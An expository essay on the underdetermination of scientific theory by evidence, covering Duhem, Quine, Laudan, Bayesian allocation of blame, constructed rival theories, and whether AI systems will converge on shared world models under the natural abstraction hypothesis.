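# The underdetermination of theory by evidence: how far it reaches, and whether capable AI systems will share a world model

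## What underdetermination claims and why it matters for shared world models

In the philosophy of science, underdetermination is the situation in which the evidence does not settle which theory, or which change of belief, is right. It bears on how far scientists may trust their best theories about things nobody can see, and on the newer question of whether capable AI systems that learn from the same world will model it in the same way.

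The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* introduces the idea with a shopping example. Someone spends ten dollars on apples at one dollar each and oranges at two dollars each. She can't have bought six oranges, but she could have bought one orange and eight apples, two and six, three and four, or four and two. The total alone doesn't show which of these four purchases she made. If we also learn that her bag holds seven pieces of fruit, we know she bought three oranges and four apples, because none of the other combinations adds up to seven.

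Scientists face the same problem whenever they try to infer a cause from a correlation. Suppose children who play violent video games are more aggressive in the playground. The games may make them aggressive, aggressive children may seek out the games, or being bullied may lead to both. The correlation alone fits all three explanations.

### The basic terms

Philosophers use "underdetermination" for two different problems. *Holist underdetermination* arises after a prediction fails. Suppose we hypothesize that our shopper bought two oranges and six apples, so the bill should be ten dollars, but it turns out to be eleven. The hypothesis may be false, since three oranges and five apples would cost eleven. It may also be true, if oranges have gone up to $2.50 or the cashier made a mistake. The hypothesis implies a ten-dollar bill only when combined with assumptions about prices and cashiers,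 which are called *auxiliary hypotheses*. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics early in the twentieth century, and the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended it to all knowledge.

In *contrastive underdetermination*, the same evidence supports two or more incompatible theories, as the bill supports four purchases. This can happen without a failed prediction. How much it matters depends on how closely the rival theories match. Theories are *data-equivalent* if they fit all the data gathered so far, though they may differ on future data. They are *empirically equivalent* if they make the same predictions about everything that could be observed.

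Curves through points illustrate data equivalence. Suppose measurements at *x* = 0, 1 and 2 give *y* = 0, 1 and 2. The line *y* = *x* passes through all three points, and so does *y* = *x* + *c*·*x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2) for any number *c*, because the added term is zero at each of them. A fourth measurement at *x* = 3, where this curve has height 3 + 6*c*, would fix *c*. But one could then add any multiple of *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3), which is zero at all four points, and the new curve would fit the data equally well. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that scientists seldom arrive at fundamental theories by drawing curves through points, so the mathematics does not by itself show that science is in this position.

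A tie between theories is *transient* if further evidence could break it and *permanent* if no possible evidence could. The usual illustration of a permanent tie comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Newton's laws predict the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so nobody inside it could find out which.

Writers often use "underdetermination" for claims of very different strength. Norton (2003), in *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?*, argues against the strongest claim, that every theory, however well supported, must have rivals that all possible evidence would confirm at least as well. Norton accepts two weaker claims, neither of which implies the strongest one. Current evidence may fail to decide between theories, especially when they are new, and parts of some theories may be beyond the reach of any evidence.

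David Hume's doubt about induction does not either. Hume asked what entitles us to expect that bread will nourish us tomorrow because it always has, and saw that appealing to past regularities would assume what is in question. If that doubt is fatal, no evidence supports any theory about what nobody has yet observed, and there is no point asking whether evidence supports one theory more than another. Underdetermination is a separate problem only if we grant that evidence can support theories at all. Norton treats Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds in much the same way. Every emerald examined so far is green, but it is also "grue", meaning green if examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Taken broadly, the puzzle is that any past pattern can continue in endlessly many ways, which is Hume's problem again.

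### Why equal predictions leave only the priors

Probability theory makes it possible to say exactly what a tie is. Let H₁ and H₂ be two hypotheses and E some evidence. The general form of Bayes' theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) is, in ordinary notation:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)]

or, in words, posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds. The *prior* is the probability that a hypothesis has before one counts the evidence in question. The likelihood ratio measures how much better one hypothesis predicted that evidence than the other did.

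A screening test in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Bayesian Updating* (2022) illustrates the rule. Five people in a thousand have a disease, so the prior odds that a given person has it are 1 to 199. The test is positive for 99% of those who have the disease and 2% of those who do not. A positive result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.02, or 49.5, and raises the odds to about 1 to 4. A test that was positive for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy would be useless, because its likelihood ratio would be 1 and the odds would stay at 1 to 199.

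As with that useless test, evidence can't distinguish two theories that make the same predictions. If P(E | H₁) = P(E | H₂) for every possible E, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and even a thousand observations leave the prior odds unchanged. For example, suppose two friends of the shopper disagree about what she bought. One knows that she loves oranges and gives odds of 3 to 1 that she bought four oranges rather than one, while the other gives odds of 1 to 3. Both purchases cost ten dollars, so the bill changes neither friend's odds, however many copies they see. Counting the fruit would settle the question, since four oranges go with two apples (six pieces) and one orange goes with eight (nine pieces). Different priors do little lasting harm when evidence can distinguish the hypotheses, but when it can't, the priors alone determine which hypothesis each person favors.

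The rule also shows that "fits the data" is a loose phrase, because data can be consistent with two theories and still favor one of them. Ten heads in a row are consistent with both a fair coin and a two-headed one, but their probability is 1 in 1,024 if the coin is fair and 1 if it is two-headed. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1,024 in favor of the two-headed coin. Two theories tie only when they give the data the same probability.

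A prior that favours one tied theory over another may sum up a great deal of earlier evidence, or evidence from neighbouring fields, so the choice between them need not be a matter of taste. Many people also hold that simpler theories deserve higher priors. Much of the dispute is about whether such preferences are justified. The same question arises for learning machines, because any learner that goes beyond its data must have some *inductive bias*, something that makes it prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well.

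### What is at stake for science

Underdetermination threatens *scientific realism*, the view that successful theories are approximately true, including what they say about unobservable things. "Observable" here means perceptible to the unaided senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* gives planets and platypuses as examples of observable things, and proteins and protons as examples of unobservable ones. Realists believe in a world that exists independently of minds, take statements about protons literally, and think that science gives us knowledge of such things. Instrumentalists treat talk of protons as a tool for predicting what we can observe. Van Fraassen's constructive empiricism takes the statements literally but holds that science aims only at theories that are right about observable things. Empirically equivalent rivals don't threaten that aim, because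 if one theory is right about everything observable, so is the other.

Realists mostly rely on the miracle argument, that it would be a miracle if theories far from the truth predicted so well. Some critics reply that predictive success may be like a positive result on a medical screening test. If a test catches every case of a disease but gives a false alarm for one healthy person in ten, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 10. But if only one person in a hundred has the disease, someone who tests positive still has only about a 9% chance of being ill. The chance that a successful theory is approximately true would likewise depend on what share of candidate theories is approximately true to begin with, which nobody knows. Other philosophers answer that the miracle argument was never about probabilities of this sort. Either way, realists have to explain why a theory's success favours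 it over rivals that would have predicted exactly as well.

### The expectation that AI systems will share concepts

The *natural abstraction hypothesis*, a well-known conjecture in AI alignment (the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want), implies that underdetermination will matter less than philosophers fear. The researcher John Wentworth developed it in a series of online posts. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he conjectured that most physical systems have short summaries containing nearly all the information relevant far away from them, that a wide variety of minds and machines will learn roughly the same summaries, and that these are the concepts humans already use.

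The argument for it starts from noise. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth points out that the exact positions of a tree's molecules have no predictable effect at a distance, because the random motion of the air molecules in between drowns it out. Only a small amount of information survives, such as the tree's size, shape and species, and the concept "tree" summarizes it. A system with limited capacity that needs to predict things at a distance does well to keep that summary and drop the rest. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Chan, Lang and Jenner add that different systems mostly need to predict the same things. A mouse fleeing a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves. An animal with quite different goals would need much the same facts about the cat.

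The argument depends on limited capacity, as Wentworth admits. A simulation that followed every molecule in a forest would predict the forest perfectly without needing the concept of a tree. He expects real systems to remain far short of that for the foreseeable future, which is plausible, but the case for shared concepts still rests on the limits of learners as well as on what the world is like.

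People hope that the hypothesis, if true, would let us translate between human concepts and a machine's. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that humans care about things like family and status, not particular arrangements of particles. To build a machine that respects what people care about, we have to be able to identify those things in the machine's own model of the world. That means finding the right concepts if the machine shares ours, but there may be nothing to find if it predicts just as well with entirely different ones. In 2020 Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would contain a simple encoding of human values, but only about a 10% chance that the whole route to an aligned AI, including this step, would work in the short term.

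Critics soon objected that humans do not agree on concepts even among themselves. A commenter on the 2021 post noted that cultures and academic fields categorize the world differently, that some ancient peoples had no number zero, and that the existence of useful summaries does not mean there is only one set of them. Wentworth replied that not every mind needs every concept. Islanders near the equator, for example, may never form the concept of snow. He claims that natural concepts are discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow will not have slightly different ones. His hypothesis allows one system to track a rotating gear's speed and another its temperature. But it would fail if systems could just as well track any weighted mixture of the two, because there would then be a continuous range of concepts and no reason to prefer one over another.

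### Predicting alike, modelling alike and being right

A *world model* is a system's internal account of the states and laws that produce its observations. It normally contains *latent variables*, quantities that the system does not observe but uses to explain or predict its observations. Two systems can agree in every prediction and still have different world models. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probability to every possible value of some observable quantities but may each explain those quantities with different latent variables. They rightly trace the problem to Quine, since Alice's and Bob's models are empirically equivalent theories of those quantities, though the models may disagree about other quantities. Two AI systems with the same test score may be less alike than Alice and Bob, since equal scores do not guarantee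 the same answers.

Agreement between world models is separate from their truth. Nineteenth-century astronomers shared Newton's mechanics and so expected the same orbit for Mercury, but they were wrong, and only Einstein's general relativity explained the actual orbit. AI systems could likewise converge on the same mistake, particularly if all their data have the same gap. Correct models can also differ. A molecule-by-molecule simulation of a forest and a forester's description of it may both be correct yet share almost no concepts. Translating between a machine's world model and ours requires shared or at least matching concepts, and it would be useful even where the machine is mistaken, because people could then see the mistake.

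The kinds of evidence on these questions differ in what they can establish. A logical argument may prove that every theory has rivals, but not that any of them deserves belief. A rival constructed to match a theory's predictions proves that one tie exists, and how much that matters depends on whether the rival is more than the same theory restated. Historical cases show what scientists did when two theories predicted alike, though a few famous cases are little guide to how common such ties are. When theories in present-day science are tied, one can ask which measurement would distinguish them. The record of discarded theories is the best guide to alternatives that nobody has thought of yet, provided that today's scientists are no better at thinking of them than their predecessors were. Theorems about learners give the exact conditions under which equal predictions force matching latent variables,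 but they hold only under their assumptions. In experiments on small neural networks, researchers know the true law and can check whether a network found it, but they use toy worlds. Comparisons of large trained models examine the systems people worry about, but those models share much of their data and design, so similarities between them may come from how people built them and not from the world.

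## Logical arguments: whether any hypothesis can be saved from refutation

A failed prediction does not show which of the assumptions behind it is false. Some philosophers have drawn the stronger conclusion that nobody ever has to give up a hypothesis, because it is always possible to reject another assumption instead. That conclusion does not follow from elementary logic, and a separate argument for it has proved hard to supply.

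### Duhem's argument

Pierre Duhem thought that testing was logically simple in sciences that used little mathematics. A physiologist who believes that the front roots of the spinal nerves carry the fibers for movement can cut one and see whether part of the body stops moving but keeps its feeling. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, Duhem argued that physics is different because a physicist cannot read a single instrument without relying on theory. A galvanometer shows only a needle pointing at a number, and the physicist needs a theory of electricity to turn that into the strength of a current.

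Let H be the hypothesis under test, A all the auxiliary hypotheses together, and O the predicted observation. Duhem's argument then runs:

1. If H and A are both true, O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. Therefore H is false, or A is false, or both are.

If a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A together imply an observation O, and O does not occur, then H or A is false. In symbols, (H ∧ A) → O and ¬O together imply ¬H ∨ ¬A. The premises don't settle which is false, and if A consists of ten separate assumptions, any of eleven claims could be. A physicist who wants to conclude that H is false has to add the premise that A is true, and the refutation is only as secure as that premise. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to work out what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

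His main example is an experiment on light. Newton and his followers thought that light consisted of fast particles, while Huygens, Young and Fresnel thought that it consisted of waves in a medium called the ether. Both sides had to explain why a ray bends when it enters water at a slant. On Newton's account, the water attracts the particles as they approach and speeds them up. The pull acts at right angles to the surface, so it leaves their speed along the surface unchanged. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds in air and water, and *i* and *r* are the ray's angles to the perpendicular before and after it enters, then

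*v*₁ sin *i* = *v*₂ sin *r*, and so *v*₂/*v*₁ = sin *i* / sin *r*.

The ratio on the right is the refractive index, which is about 1.33 for water, so the particles should travel about a third faster in water than in air. In the wave theory the ratio of speeds is inverted, so light should travel about a quarter slower in water. In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the two speeds with a rotating mirror. Light that had passed through air made a colorless spot, and light that had passed through water made a greenish one. The position of the greenish spot relative to the colorless one showed that light travels more slowly in water.

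François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, expected it to settle whether light was a body or a wave. Duhem denied that it could. The prediction that light travels faster in water depends on Newton's assumptions about forces as well as on light being made of particles. If we drop the assumption that the water pulls only at right angles to its surface, the calculation above no longer works. Duhem was sure that physicists could have built a particle theory to fit Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble. He added that even refuting the particle theory conclusively would not have proved that light was a wave in the ether, because there might be a third possibility. Maxwell had since proposed one, describing light as an electrical disturbance. This last point concerns contrastive underdetermination, and it would hold even if physicists always knew which assumption to blame.

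Nobody built that particle theory, but another of Duhem's cases suggests that such rescues can be substantial. Otto Wiener set out to refute Franz Neumann's claim that polarized light vibrates parallel to its plane of polarization. If Neumann was right, two crossing beams should have produced a certain pattern of light and dark bands, but no such bands appeared. Wiener had assumed, however, that the brightness of light measures the average kinetic energy of its vibrations. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's claim fits the result if brightness measures average potential energy instead, which is a definite physical proposal and not an absurd one.

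### Neptune, Vulcan and good sense

Twice in the nineteenth century, a planet strayed from its predicted orbit and astronomers had to decide which of the assumptions behind the prediction was wrong. Gillies (1995) explains in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* that Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravity imply nothing observable about the solar system by themselves. To predict the orbits, astronomers also had to assume, among other things, that only gravity acts on the planets and that the Sun is far heavier than any of them.

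Uranus, then the most distant known planet, did not follow the orbit astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They worked out the mass and position an eighth would need to pull Uranus off course. In September 1846 observers found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place.

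Mercury also departed from its predicted orbit. The point where it comes closest to the Sun moves around the Sun slightly faster than Newton's theory implies. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the excess at 41.24 ± 2.09 arcseconds per century, which is little more than a hundredth of a degree. Le Verrier had again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, inside Mercury's orbit, but nobody could find it. This time Newton's theory was wrong. Einstein's general relativity, which replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915, gave an excess of 42.89 arcseconds per century with no extra planet.

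The two problems looked alike beforehand, and Le Verrier could not have known by logic alone that he would be right about one and wrong about the other. Astronomers told them apart by further observation. A planet massive enough to disturb its neighbor ought to be visible in a telescope, so they could test each auxiliary hypothesis by looking for the planet.

Duhem thought that physicists rely on "good sense" to decide when to patch a theory and when to abandon it, so he did not take his argument to mean that they may believe whatever they like. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory of light for years by adding one correction after another, but he gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not force him to, but Duhem thought that holding out any longer would have been unreasonable. Duhem admitted that good sense is vague and that both sides in a dispute usually claim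 to have it. He still expected such disputes to end, and to end sooner if scientists could put aside vanity and self-interest.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duhem's appeal to good sense offers little reassurance, given the cases of Neptune and Vulcan. Looking for an unseen planet was sensible both times, but only Neptune existed. Gillies points out that Duhem himself opposed atomism, Maxwell's electrodynamics and relativity, all of which proved successful. Duhem had written that Newton's law of gravity was provisional and might need changing, but when Einstein changed it, Duhem dismissed relativity in a wartime pamphlet as an aberration of the German mind. Gillies thinks Duhem was right about the need for good sense but left open the hard question of what it consists of. This seems fair, since the term names the ability to identify the faulty hypothesis without explaining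 how people do it.

### Quine's web of belief

Quine extended Duhem's point beyond physics in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). There he attacked the idea that some statements, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true purely because of what their words mean, and that no experience could therefore count against them. He pictured our beliefs as a single fabric that touches experience only at its edges. Reports of what we see and hear lie near the edges, and physics, mathematics and logic lie further in. When experience conflicts with our beliefs, we have to change some of them, but we have a great deal of choice about which.

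Quine concluded that "any statement can be held true come what may" if we make drastic enough changes to our other beliefs. Philosophers have argued over this claim ever since. Someone who walks down Elm Street and sees no brick houses could still insist that they are there by pleading hallucination. Conversely, no statement is safe from revision. Some people had even proposed giving up the law of the excluded middle, the logical principle that every statement is either true or not true, to simplify quantum mechanics. Quine saw no difference in principle between that change and replacing Newton's physics with Einstein's.

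Quine didn't think all these changes were equally sensible. If we saw no brick houses on Elm Street, we would normally just stop believing there were any, because we prefer to disturb our other beliefs as little as possible. In his view, only this preference separates the edge of the fabric from the middle. A belief is near the edge if we would readily give it up when experience goes against it.

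Gillies shows that Duhem and Quine held different views, although philosophers often speak of "the Duhem–Quine thesis". Duhem confined his argument to physics and thought that Aristotle had settled the laws of deduction for all time. He also assumed that an experiment tests a limited group of hypotheses, whereas Quine held that it tests the whole of science. Duhem would have called it unreasonable to cling to a theory whatever the evidence, while Quine had no theory of good sense and spoke only of pragmatic considerations.

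Quine was right that logic and mathematics are open to revision, or at least more nearly right than Duhem, who thought that common sense had established Euclid's geometry beyond doubt. General relativity uses a different geometry. But it is hard to believe that every experiment tests all our beliefs. Gillies remarks that Adams and Le Verrier, who worked on the orbit of Uranus, did not need to assume that bees collect nectar to make honey. A failed prediction casts doubt on a belief only if the prediction depends on it. Without the belief about bees, Newton's laws and the remaining assumptions still imply the wrong orbit for Uranus, so giving it up would not correct the prediction. A prediction can depend on many beliefs, but in practice they are far fewer than all the beliefs we hold.

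Gillies also thinks that Duhem overstated his case within physics. According to Kepler's first law, each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, so a set of observed positions that fit no such ellipse would refute it, apparently without any auxiliaries. Duhem's answer to this sort of example was that astronomers work out a planet's position using the optics of telescopes and corrections for the bending of light in the atmosphere, and they could question those too. Kepler's law can be tested by itself only once everyone accepts the observed positions. Scientists usually do agree on such things, which is a large part of why Duhem's problem seldom stops research.

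### Whether there is always a replacement

Quine's sentence can mean two things, and the difference matters. It may mean that we can always make a hypothesis *consistent* with a failed prediction. That is easy to prove whenever the prediction needed auxiliaries, since we can simply withdraw one of them. But the sentence may also mean that we can always find a new set of auxiliaries, A′, from which, together with H, we could have *predicted* what actually happened:

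(H ∧ A′) → ¬O.

If a hypothesis H wrongly predicts O, it is easy to find an assumption A′ that reconciles H with the result, provided any A′ will do. A′ could simply be "if H is true, then O will not occur". For example, a defender of Newton's optics could add the assumption that if light consists of particles, it travels more slowly in water. The slower speed then follows, but we learn nothing about light. The claim that any hypothesis can be saved is interesting only if A′ has to be a real hypothesis about forces, planets or instruments.

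Adolf Grünbaum, a philosopher of physics, objected that nobody had shown that such an A′ always exists. Laudan agrees in *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990) that neither Quine nor anyone else had produced a general proof. In a letter to Grünbaum in the early 1960s, Quine granted that the thesis was untenable unless taken trivially, and said he had used it only to argue that meaning belongs to large groups of statements and not to single sentences. In 1975 he added that it would be wrong to treat all statements equally, because science rests on a strong presumption in favor of observation.

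Duhem needed no such concession. Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Grünbaum and others misread him. Duhem held that no experiment conclusively refutes a hypothesis by itself, but it does not follow that every hypothesis can be saved by adjusting other assumptions. Similarly, a detective who cannot yet prove which of eleven suspects is guilty has no reason to think any particular suspect could produce an alibi. Duhem did say that a particle theory could have survived Foucault's experiment, but that was a bold guess about one theory.

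Grünbaum's objection shows that the bold claim is unproved, but not that it is false. Poincaré's rescue of Neumann and the discovery of Neptune prove that good replacements sometimes exist. For most abandoned theories, nobody knows whether a good replacement existed, because few people kept looking.

### What is possible and what is reasonable

Even if a replacement always existed, it wouldn't follow that we ought to accept it. Laudan argues that the dramatic versions of underdetermination confuse what is logically possible with what is reasonable. Quine's claim that "any statement can be held true" is well known if it means only that people can cling to a belief against all the evidence, but he gave no argument that doing so is always rational.

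Withdrawing an auxiliary assumption can leave a theory unable to make predictions, as the case of Uranus shows. An astronomer who stopped assuming that there were seven planets, without replacing that assumption, would have made Newton's laws consistent with the observations but could no longer have calculated where Uranus or any other planet would be. The laws would have lost the successful predictions that were the main reason to believe them. Laudan concludes that consistency with the evidence is far weaker than support from it, and that even a theory that implies the evidence may get little support from it, for instance if someone built the theory from those data.

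Laudan also separates the claim that *some* rival to a theory always has equal support from the claim that *every* rival does. The shopper's ten-dollar bill was consistent with four possible purchases, but it ruled out six oranges. Observing green emeralds may not decide between "all emeralds are green" and Goodman's "all emeralds are grue", but it refutes "all emeralds are red". Evidence would be useless for choosing between theories only if every rival had equal support, in which case it would be no more reasonable to believe that the Earth is round than that it is flat. Laudan notes that by 1960 Quine had retreated to the weaker claim about some rival, which Quine later defended with examples of equivalent theories.

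To show that evidence can settle a choice between theories, Laudan describes an eighteenth-century dispute about the shape of the Earth. According to Newton's theory, the Earth's rotation should make it bulge at the equator. The followers of Descartes expected a perfect sphere, or one stretched toward the poles. The Academy of Sciences in Paris sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to take measurements, using surveying methods that both sides accepted. Most of the scientists who assembled the evidence sympathized with Descartes, but they agreed with everyone else that the Earth was wider at the equator. Laudan suggests that they were following a simple rule. When two theories make conflicting predictions that can be tested without assuming either theory, scientists should accept the one that predicted correctly and reject the other. By that rule, the measurements favored Newton over Descartes,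 though Laudan doesn't claim that they proved Newton right or ruled out every other theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that rules like this one also belong to the web of belief. If even logic is open to revision, so are our standards of good reasoning. Someone who wants to keep Descartes's physics could change the rule instead, and might then count as reasonable by the new standards. Laudan can't simply appeal to the rule against Quine, because Quine asks why we keep it.

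This reply shows that we cannot justify our standards from outside all our beliefs, and that "reasonable" always means reasonable by some standard. But it doesn't show that the followers of Descartes had a reasonable way to save his theory in the actual dispute, since they accepted the rule themselves. Scientists rely on the same rule whenever they test one drug or bridge design against another, so anyone who dropped it to save the theory would have had to rethink all those cases too. If we push the reply further, it becomes a doubt about whether any standard of reasoning deserves our trust. That doubt is serious, but like Hume's doubt about induction, it applies equally to every belief and gives us no special reason to distrust scientific theories.

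Much of the controversy comes from sociology. The philosopher Mary Hesse argued that if logic and data do not settle which theory to accept, it is a short step to explaining scientists' choices by social factors. Laudan answers that the logical relations between statements imply nothing about what causes people to believe them. He also criticizes the sociologist David Bloor for concluding, from the observation that evidence sometimes fails to change scientists' minds, that it never has to. By the same reasoning, surgery would never be the right treatment for gallstones, because it is not always necessary and does not always cure them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more sympathetic to the sociologists, but agrees that the failure of evidence to settle a choice between theories does not by itself show what explains the choice. Scientists' interests may explain it in some cases,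 and one has to study those cases to find out.

### Dividing the blame with probabilities

When a prediction fails, deductive logic alone can't show which of the assumptions behind it is false. But scientists usually trust some of those assumptions more than others before the test, and Bayes' theorem shows how that should affect which one they blame. The philosopher Jon Dorling worked this out in 1979. In his main example, nineteenth-century astronomers found that Newton's theory accounted for only part of the Moon's apparent gradual acceleration. Their calculation had assumed that the tides had no noticeable effect, so either the theory or that assumption was wrong.

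Suppose the astronomers give the theory a prior of 0.9 and the auxiliary a prior of 0.6, and treat the two as independent. Each can be true or false, so there are four possibilities. The table shows the prior of each possibility, the probability of the observed result if that possibility holds, and the product of these two numbers.

| What is true | Prior | Probability of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
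| Theory and auxiliary | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Theory only | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.018 |
| Auxiliary only | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.00006 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.02006. To find the new probability of the theory, we divide the products for the rows in which it is true by this total, which gives 0.018/0.02006, or about 0.897. The same calculation for the auxiliary gives 0.00006/0.02006, or about 0.003. The theory's probability has barely fallen and the auxiliary's is now close to zero, though the result contradicted only the two of them together. Astronomers today explain the missing part of the effect by the tides, which slow the Earth's rotation.

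The outcome depends heavily on the numbers. Before the result, the odds of "theory only" against "auxiliary only" were 0.36 to 0.06, or 6 to 1. The result was 50 times as probable under "theory only" (0.05 against 0.001), which raises the odds to 300 to 1. The likelihoods therefore affected the outcome more than the priors did. Even an astronomer who started out trusting the auxiliary more, with 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary, would end up with about 0.56 for the theory and 0.07 for the auxiliary.

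The most important figure is therefore 0.001, the probability of the result if the theory is false and the auxiliary true. It is low because no known rival theory predicted anything like the observed effect. But "the theory is false" also covers theories that nobody has thought of, and it is hard to say what those would predict. If someone invents a good rival and the figure rises to 0.5, the theory's probability drops to 0.36 while the auxiliary's stays at 0.6, so the blame moves to the theory. Similarly, the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit had been known for decades, and it became strong evidence against Newton's theory once Einstein had a theory that predicted it.

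In 2001 Michael Strevens offered a different version, meant to isolate the effect that a failed prediction has simply by ruling out the combination of theory and auxiliary. In the example, this means giving the result the same probability in all three remaining cases. The theory's probability then falls to 0.36/0.46, or about 0.78, and the auxiliary's to 0.06/0.46, or about 0.13. The auxiliary still takes most of the blame, and we no longer have to guess how well unknown theories would have predicted the result. Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman objected in 2005 that this simplification is much stronger than it looks and leaves out too much of Duhem's problem. The case of Mercury illustrates their worry, because it mattered a great deal there that one alternative predicted the discrepancy and the others did not.

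These calculations explain why it can be rational to protect a well-supported theory by changing an auxiliary. Gershman (2019), who takes up the Bayesian approach, points out that this habit led to the discovery of Neptune, though psychologists often regard it as a flaw in human reasoning. But the calculations can't show which of two scientists with different priors is right. For this reason Mayo, in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, denies that the approach solves Duhem's problem. Mayo argues that scientists often find the faulty assumption by testing the auxiliaries separately. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends a similar answer in the tradition of Karl Popper, who held that science advances through attempts to refute its hypotheses. On this view, auxiliaries can pass or fail tests of their own, and scientists can use the results as a guide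 when a prediction fails.

Mayo is right that separate tests contribute most to deciding whether the theory or an auxiliary is at fault, and Bayes' theorem can show how much they achieve. If independent experiments had raised the auxiliary's probability from 0.6 to 0.999 before the prediction failed, with the other original numbers unchanged, the failure would have lowered the theory's probability from 0.9 to about 0.30 and the auxiliary's to about 0.67. Two scientists who began with quite different opinions of the auxiliary would also have agreed much more closely after seeing those experiments. Each separate test relies on its own auxiliaries, as the search for Vulcan relied on telescopes, so Duhem's problem never disappears completely. But these are usually different assumptions from the ones in dispute, and scientists have often tested them many times before.

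## Constructed rivals: whether theories made by recipe are real competitors

Contrastive underdetermination requires a second theory that fits the same evidence as the first, and for most of science nobody has one to offer. Quine wrote in 1975 that there are "surely" other hypothetical structures with the same observable effects as the ones scientists believe in, but he gave no separate argument for this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* point out. Other philosophers have tried to supply an argument with recipes that turn any theory T into another theory with the same observable consequences. If one recipe worked, every theory would have an empirically equivalent rival. *Does every theory have empirically equivalent rivals?* (Kukla 1996) sets out the best-known recipes. The dispute is mostly about whether the theories they produce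 count as rivals.

### Keeping the consequences without the theory

In the 1950s the logician William Craig showed how to reduce a theory to its observable consequences. His method starts with a theory T written in a formal language, whose vocabulary is divided into observational words, such as "red", and theoretical ones, such as "electron". A computer could then list everything that follows from T and delete every statement containing a theoretical word, leaving an endless list of T's observable consequences. Craig also found a way to turn this list into proper axioms, which requires that one can always check whether a given sentence is an axiom. He kept the first statement as it was, replaced the second with two copies of itself joined by "and", the third with three copies, and so on. To check a sentence, one counts the copies and sees whether the repeated statement is at that place in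 the original list.

The reduced theory does not compete with T, because T implies all of it. Someone who believes in electrons can accept every line. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the reduction does not address the original worry, which was that the evidence might support several accounts of what lies behind the phenomena. We already knew that we could believe in the phenomena alone. Laudan and the philosopher Jarrett Leplin wrote in 1991 that such recipes produce something that is "manifestly not an alternative theory", and that they knew of no recipe for genuine competitors. Votsis, in *The Epistemological Status of Scientific Theories*, agrees that these products are not alternatives but denies that much follows from the lack of a known recipe for genuine ones. Some sets of numbers have members even though no computer program could list them all, and a theory could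 likewise have rivals that no recipe produces.

The simplest way to get a conflict with T is to add that T is false. This gives one of Kukla's rivals:

T′ = O(T) ∧ ¬T,

where O(T) stands for all of T's observable consequences. If T is the theory that gases consist of molecules, T′ is the claim that balloons and pressure gauges always behave exactly as they would if gases consisted of molecules, but that the theory is false. We can call T′ the *bare denial* of T. Norton describes a stronger version, which denies every theoretical claim in T. The difference matters. If gases do consist of molecules but T gives slightly the wrong mass for one of them, and nobody could ever observe the error, then the bare denial is true and Norton's version is false.

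### How probable the bare denial is

The bare denial sounds so contrived that it is tempting to give it a probability close to zero. That would be a mistake, because it isn't a single theory. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be all the theories that conflict with T but share its observable consequences, whether or not anyone has thought of them. (Some may have further consequences on matters about which T is silent.) The bare denial is true if any one of them is true, so

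T′ = T₁ ∨ T₂ ∨ T₃ ∨ …

T implies O(T), so O(T) can be true in only two ways, with T or without it. Therefore

P(O(T)) = P(T) + P(T′).

A chemist who is 95% sure that all of T's observable consequences are true, and 80% sure of T itself, has to give T′ a probability of 15%. Only someone almost as sure of T as of its observable consequences can treat the bare denial as negligible.

Rivals that are each less probable than T can also be more probable than T when taken together. Frost-Arnold (2018), in *Extra weak underdetermination*, uses this against realists, but for theories that fit the data gathered so far, not for strict empirical equivalents. Suppose exactly three hypotheses fit the data, and T has a probability of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. T is then the most probable of the three but is still more likely to be false than true. On this argument, opponents of realism need only show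 that the rivals have a combined probability of at least one half, even if no single rival is as good as T.

Norton objects that if the world looks exactly as though T were true, this must support T's theoretical claims more than their negations. He is partly right. Suppose T and T′ each start with a probability of 0.1, and there is a 0.8 probability that some of T's observable consequences are false. If all of them turn out to be true, that possibility is ruled out, and T and T′ rise to 0.5 each. The negation of T falls from 0.9 to 0.5, so the evidence favors T over its negation. But it doesn't favor T over T′, because T′ was built to make the same predictions.

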